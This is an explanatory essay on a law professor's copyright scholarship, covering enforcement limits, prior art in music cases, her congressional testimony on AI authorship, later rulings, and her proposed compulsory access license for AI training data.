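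García instead proposes limits on when copyright owners can enforce their rights and on what they can win. Under current law, owners generally have three years to sue, and statutory damages can reach $150,000 per work only if the infringement was willful. Tighter limits could discourage owners from waiting to sue until a use becomes valuable. They could also hurt independent musicians, who may need longer to discover an infringement and may depend on the prospect of damages to find a lawyer.

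To learn how often enforcement doesn't match owners' economic losses, researchers would need a sample of infringements that includes those nobody acted on. YouTube's Content ID system might provide something close. It lets owners block a video, collect its advertising revenue or only track it. García cites a figure of more than four million claims a day processed by YouTube in late 2021. With access to the owners' choices, researchers could study enforcement on the same scale as her work on sales.

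When an owner sues over a song, earlier songs often become evidence. *Authoring Prior Art* (2022), by García and Vanderbilt law professor Joseph Fishman, examines this use of older music. In patent law, "prior art" is what existed before an invention, and the invention must be new compared with it to be patented. Copyright has no such test, so a songwriter can own a melody that resembles an old one as long as she didn't copy it. But defendants in music cases still bring in older songs to argue that the two works share only common material that nobody owns. Led Zeppelin did this in its successful defense of "Stairway to Heaven", when its expert testified that musicians had used the descending line at issue for centuries. Such evidence can protect musicians from claims over commonplace material, but it helps most when a defendant can afford an expert to find it.

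## AI, access to content and her current research

A songwriter who gets a melody from an AI system may not own that melody. García testified about this problem on April 10, 2024, as one of four witnesses before the House subcommittee that handles copyright. Her research has since shifted from who owns AI output to who can access the material that AI companies train on.

### The 2024 testimony

According to the House Judiciary Committee's transcript, *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property* (2024), García said that works AI generates wholly or substantially do not merit copyright, but that works it generates only in part may. She also said that Congress had no need to legislate "at this time", and stressed that phrase again under questioning.

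She used testimony itself as her example. If she told ChatGPT to write congressional testimony and gave it no topic or argument, she could neither predict nor control the text. She would have supplied only an idea, and copyright protects the expression of ideas, not the ideas. Nobody else would have a good claim to copyright either, because an AI system is not a legal person and needs no copyright to motivate it, and its programmer already has a copyright in the code.

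In García's alternative example, she gives the AI system a topic, arguments and conclusions, revises the result over several rounds, and puts a few of its sentences into a draft she has written separately. She thought she should get a copyright in this version because it would reflect her own conception and effort.

This version adds repeated prompting and human writing, so it leaves open whether prompting alone could be enough. When Representative Adam Schiff asked where she would draw the line, García said she wished she knew. She would ask whether the final product reflects a human's original conception, and she agreed with Schiff that this is hard to define.

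García compared the one-line prompt to the "monkey selfies", pictures that macaques took with a photographer's camera. She told the subcommittee that a court had denied the photographer a copyright because he contributed too little. According to the Congressional Research Service, however, the court held only that the monkey could not sue under the Copyright Act. It did not rule on the photographer's own claim. The case therefore supports García's slogan, "No human, no copyright", better than it supports her view of how much a human has to contribute.

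Sandra Aistars, a law professor at George Mason University who once ran the Copyright Alliance, wanted to start from what the human did, asking whether the artist had an idea for the work and stayed true to it while using the AI. The Copyright Office instead asks applicants to disclose and disclaim any significant AI content. Aistars thought this made artists break their work into parts in a way that has little to do with how they create. She also warned that artists who use AI would lose both copyright protection and payment for training, since AI companies could train on unprotected works for free.

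The two professors' views were closer than this suggests. Aistars agreed that a bare request for a science fiction trailer would not be enough, and García conceded that the Office's approach involved "tricky line drawing". Aistars's test would be easier on artists, but an official reading an application can't easily tell whether someone stayed true to a creative vision.

Representative Jerrold Nadler asked whether denying copyright would just teach people to hide their use of AI. García hoped that having to sign a truthful application would deter some people. She was more worried about a flood of copyrights. She said that if she generated 8,000 pictures of a cat in a tub, soon nobody else could draw one. This overstates the danger, because copyright doesn't stop anyone from independently drawing a similar cat, but a person with 8,000 registrations could still be a nuisance.

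García also said that if training on copyrighted works without permission turns out to be infringement, nothing the system produces could be copyrighted. That is probably too broad. The Copyright Act denies protection to the parts of a work that unlawfully use earlier material, and many AI outputs contain no recognizable piece of any earlier work. García made a similar point later in the hearing, saying that such outputs aren't derivative works because they can't be traced to a particular original.

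She argued against legislation because nobody yet knew what to ask for. The Copyright Office had issued only four registration decisions on generative AI, two of them about partly generated works, and was still reviewing more than 10,000 public comments. Courts had also handled earlier technologies, such as the digitization of books, without a special rule for each. The subcommittee's chair, Darrell Issa, replied that Congress has a long history of wanting to prevent excessive litigation. Leaving the question to the courts can be very expensive for the artist in a test case.

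### What the Copyright Office and the courts have decided since

The U.S. Copyright Office gave its main answer in January 2025, in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2*. Like García, it concluded that existing law is enough and new legislation isn't needed. It was stricter than she was about prompts. A few months earlier, she had told Georgetown Law that enough human involvement in the prompting might justify a copyright. The Office decided that, with the tools then available, prompts alone do not give users enough control to make them authors of the output, even if they revise the prompts many times. People can own what they write themselves, their creative changes to the AI's output, and a creative arrangement of it. In García's example, she would own her draft and perhaps the way she worked the AI's sentences into it, but not the sentences themselves.

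Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register copyright in a picture, listing his AI system as its only author. A federal appeals court ruled against him in 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case on March 2, 2026, as Mills reported in *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright* (2026). The refusal leaves the ruling in place but sets no national precedent.

Jason Allen's case is closer to the line García could not draw. Allen used the image generator Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won a prize at the 2022 Colorado State Fair, and says he entered at least 624 prompts. The Office refused to register the picture, and he sued. In its *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Office asked the court to uphold the refusal. According to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026), the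 court had still not ruled in July 2026, almost four years after Allen applied.

The case is also relevant to Nadler's question. According to The Fashion Law's *Copyright Office Doubles Down on AI Authorship Stance in the Midjourney Case*, Allen's application did not mention AI, and the Office knew he had used it only because of the publicity over the prize. He applied before the Office had published its guidance on disclosure, so the omission isn't evidence of bad faith. But the Office would probably not have noticed the same omission in an application for an obscure picture.

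Issa's worry about litigation looks reasonable so far. In *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*, Harfield (2026) counted eight new AI copyright lawsuits that month. Kim noted in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from August 2026* that music publishers had brought most of August's new suits. Many of these suits are probably about training, so they may do little to clarify authorship.

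### From refusals to license to AI

At the hearing, Representative Zoe Lofgren asked whether AI companies that infringe in training should have to pay compensation rather than shut down their systems. García agreed that compensation made more sense for innovation and said she also hoped for a carefully designed compulsory license. She has since returned to that idea in a project on competition.

The project began as "Refusal to License", which García described to Georgetown Law in October 2024 as a collaboration with a former student. Her example was Spotify, which bought the podcast company Gimlet and then pulled Gimlet's shows from other services. A month later she lectured on the subject at CREATe, a copyright research center in Glasgow. In her abstract (CREATe, 2024), she wrote that people used to worry about mergers between similar companies, such as two record labels. Noti-Victor and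 Tang (2024), in *Antitrust Regulation of Copyright Markets*, describe how a decade of acquisitions left a handful of giant producers in music and film. García was more concerned with vertical integration, where a content producer and a content distributor have the same owner. Some of these combined companies then refuse to license their works to competing distributors.

García objected that this is not what copyright is for, and that it could make the public think less of copyright. In industries with few companies, it can also cut others off from something they need to do business. Antitrust law offers limited help, because American companies can generally choose whom they deal with. The Supreme Court has reaffirmed that right in two cases. Neither involved intellectual property, so Sakkopoulos (2025), in *The Unqualified Right to Unilaterally Refuse to License*, considers it an open question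 whether the right applies to licensing.

Refusing a license isn't always harmful. A service may pay for a show only because the show will attract subscribers, and it might commission fewer shows if it had to share them. Exclusivity can also end without intervention. By 2024, Spotify had put several of its exclusive podcasts back on rival services, apparently to reach a larger audience.

García continued to present the project under new names. According to her Bluesky posts, she presented a paper on copyright, access and competition at Boston University in December 2024, gave a talk called "Access Denied" in March 2025, and spoke at Michigan in November 2025 about "access bottlenecks" in streaming and generative AI. In October 2026, her Georgetown Law faculty page listed no full-length article from the project. The fullest published version is a short 2025 article for ProMarket, in which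 AI has become central to the argument.

### The digital enclosure loop

In the ProMarket article, García argues that big AI developers are securing the best human-made text through exclusive deals with its owners. She calls the resulting advantage a "data moat". She says archives from before about 2022 are especially valuable because the internet is filling with AI-generated text, and models trained mostly on such text may get steadily worse. OpenAI reportedly agreed to pay News Corp $250 million over five years for access to *The Wall Street Journal* and other publications. A startup can't match that payment or offer a publisher early use of the most advanced AI tools.

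García thinks vertical integration makes the problem worse by creating a "digital enclosure loop". Her illustration is a streaming platform that produces its own shows and works with an AI developer:

1. The platform keeps its shows exclusive, which attracts subscribers.
2. It collects data on what those subscribers watch and how they behave.
3. Its AI partner trains on both the shows and the data.
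4. The improved AI gives subscribers better recommendations, translations or even new shows, so more people subscribe and the cycle begins again.

A competitor without the shows can't collect the same data, and without the data it can't build the same AI.

The loop is plausible, but García's evidence for it is thin. Netflix's recommendations give it a well-known advantage, but the company built them without an exclusive AI partner. Her other examples are Meta's $14 billion investment in Scale AI and xAI's acquisition of Twitter. Scale AI prepares training data and is not a media company, so only the Twitter deal gives an AI developer a large store of content. The loop also works only if each round brings a worthwhile gain. If data on the hundred-millionth subscriber's viewing habits improves the AI very little, a smaller competitor can catch up.

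García doubts that existing law would work quickly enough. Fair use might let a startup train a model without a license, but the startup might have to win a lawsuit to be sure. Google could afford the litigation over its book scanning, which lasted about a decade, but a startup could not. Winning might not settle the matter either, since courts decide fair use case by case. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a federal judge found in 2025 that training a model could be fair use but treated pirated copies differently. García also thinks that the Supreme Court's 2023 decision on Andy Warhol's portraits of Prince made the doctrine less favorable to commercial users.

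She criticizes antitrust because a market can change before a case ends. She cites the Federal Trade Commission's suit against Meta, which challenged acquisitions that the government had allowed years earlier. The outcome of that case later supported her point. In November 2025 a judge ruled for Meta, largely because TikTok had changed the market that the government said Meta monopolized.

### How the compulsory access license would work

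García's remedy is a compulsory access license, a statutory license that would open exclusively licensed content to other licensees after a fixed period. It would be a penalty default, or unattractive fallback, like the one in her 2014 article, except that Congress would create it deliberately.

The process starts when a content owner signs an exclusive deal. The deal can stay exclusive for a limited time, and García suggests six months. After that, anyone can use the content at a statutory rate, which she would set somewhat below the efficient market rate. An existing body such as the Copyright Royalty Board, which sets rates for music, could set and adjust the rate. The owner cannot refuse a licensee who meets the conditions. Owners can avoid these terms by not signing exclusive deals.

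In a hypothetical example, a newspaper publisher has three possible customers, one large AI developer and two startups. Each would pay $5 million a year for a nonexclusive license. The statutory rate is $4 million. On January 1, 2028, the large developer offers $8 million for six months of exclusive access to the publisher's archive. On July 1, the startups can license the archive at the statutory rate, and the large developer switches to that rate too.

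| Period | Exclusive deal first | Open to all from the start |
|---|---|---|
| January–June 2028 | $8 million | $7.5 million |
| July–December 2028 | $6 million | $7.5 million |
| 2029 | $12 million | $15 million |
| Total | $26 million | $30 million |

The publisher earns more over two years by selling to everyone, which is the result García wants. But if the large developer would pay more than $12 million for its head start, the publisher should take the exclusive deal, and the startups have to wait until July.

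García's license would at least pay copyright owners. She contrasts it with OpenAI's plan, which the company soon dropped, to let its video generator Sora 2 use copyrighted works unless the owners opted out. When the plan became public, she suggested on Bluesky that it might reflect OpenAI's assessment of the risks in such a competitive business: "Move fast and ask forgiveness!"

### Would the license open the market?

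The largest difficulty is that some of the deals García calls exclusive are not exclusive. Reddit licensed its content to Google a few months before its deal with OpenAI. The Associated Press, another of her examples, signed with OpenAI in 2023 and with Google in 2025. Only exclusive dealing triggers the license, so it would not apply to Reddit or the Associated Press.

The license would also be easy to avoid. In the example, the publisher could offer everyone the same nonexclusive deal for $50 million a year. Only the large developer could afford it, so the startups would be as badly off as under an exclusive deal, but nothing would trigger the license. García also describes the license as a fallback for when bargaining fails because one side has too much market power. To serve that purpose, it would need a trigger based on price or market power, and regulators would then have to make the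 slow, case-by-case judgments she wants to avoid.

The trigger may also miss the integrated companies that prompted the project. Spotify didn't need an exclusive license from Gimlet after buying it, because it owned the shows. Unless the law treats keeping one's own content as exclusive dealing, companies could escape the license by merging, which would encourage the vertical integration García worries about.

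Whether competitors would wait out the six months depends on what they need. An archive of old articles is about as useful for training in July as in January, so a developer would have little reason to pay much for a head start, and a startup could wait. But a chatbot that answers questions about current events can't use today's news six months late. The law would have to specify whether the six months start when the parties sign the deal or when each article comes out. If they start with each article, competitors would always be half a year behind.

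Setting the rate would be harder than for music, where a board can set a fee per play or a share of revenue. A model may train on an article once and then answer millions of questions, and nobody can easily tell which answers depended on the article. Permission to copy is also less useful without the files, so the license would probably have to require owners to deliver their archives in a usable form. Reddit's users generally keep the copyrights in their own posts, which means much of what Reddit sells is convenient access.

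A more basic objection is that data may not be what keeps startups out. According to a 2026 paper from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University, data is not a barrier to entry at all. The reported News Corp price comes to $50 million a year, while companies that build the largest general models spend billions on computing, so a startup that can't afford the archive couldn't afford to build such a model anyway. And if higher courts accept that training on lawfully bought copies is fair use, developers could buy many works for training at ordinary prices. García's argument is stronger for specialized products. A startup that wants to answer questions about company finances may find no good substitute for a particular financial newspaper, and it can build on someone else's model without paying to train a large one.

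Christian Peukert, who wrote for the same ProMarket symposium, proposes standardized access. If standard terms applied to every developer from the first day, there would be no exclusive deal to identify and no waiting period. But owners would lose the choice García wants to preserve, and a badly chosen rate would do more damage because nobody could bargain around it. Her license burdens owners who already sell widely less, but for the same reason it doesn't limit a high price they charge to everyone.
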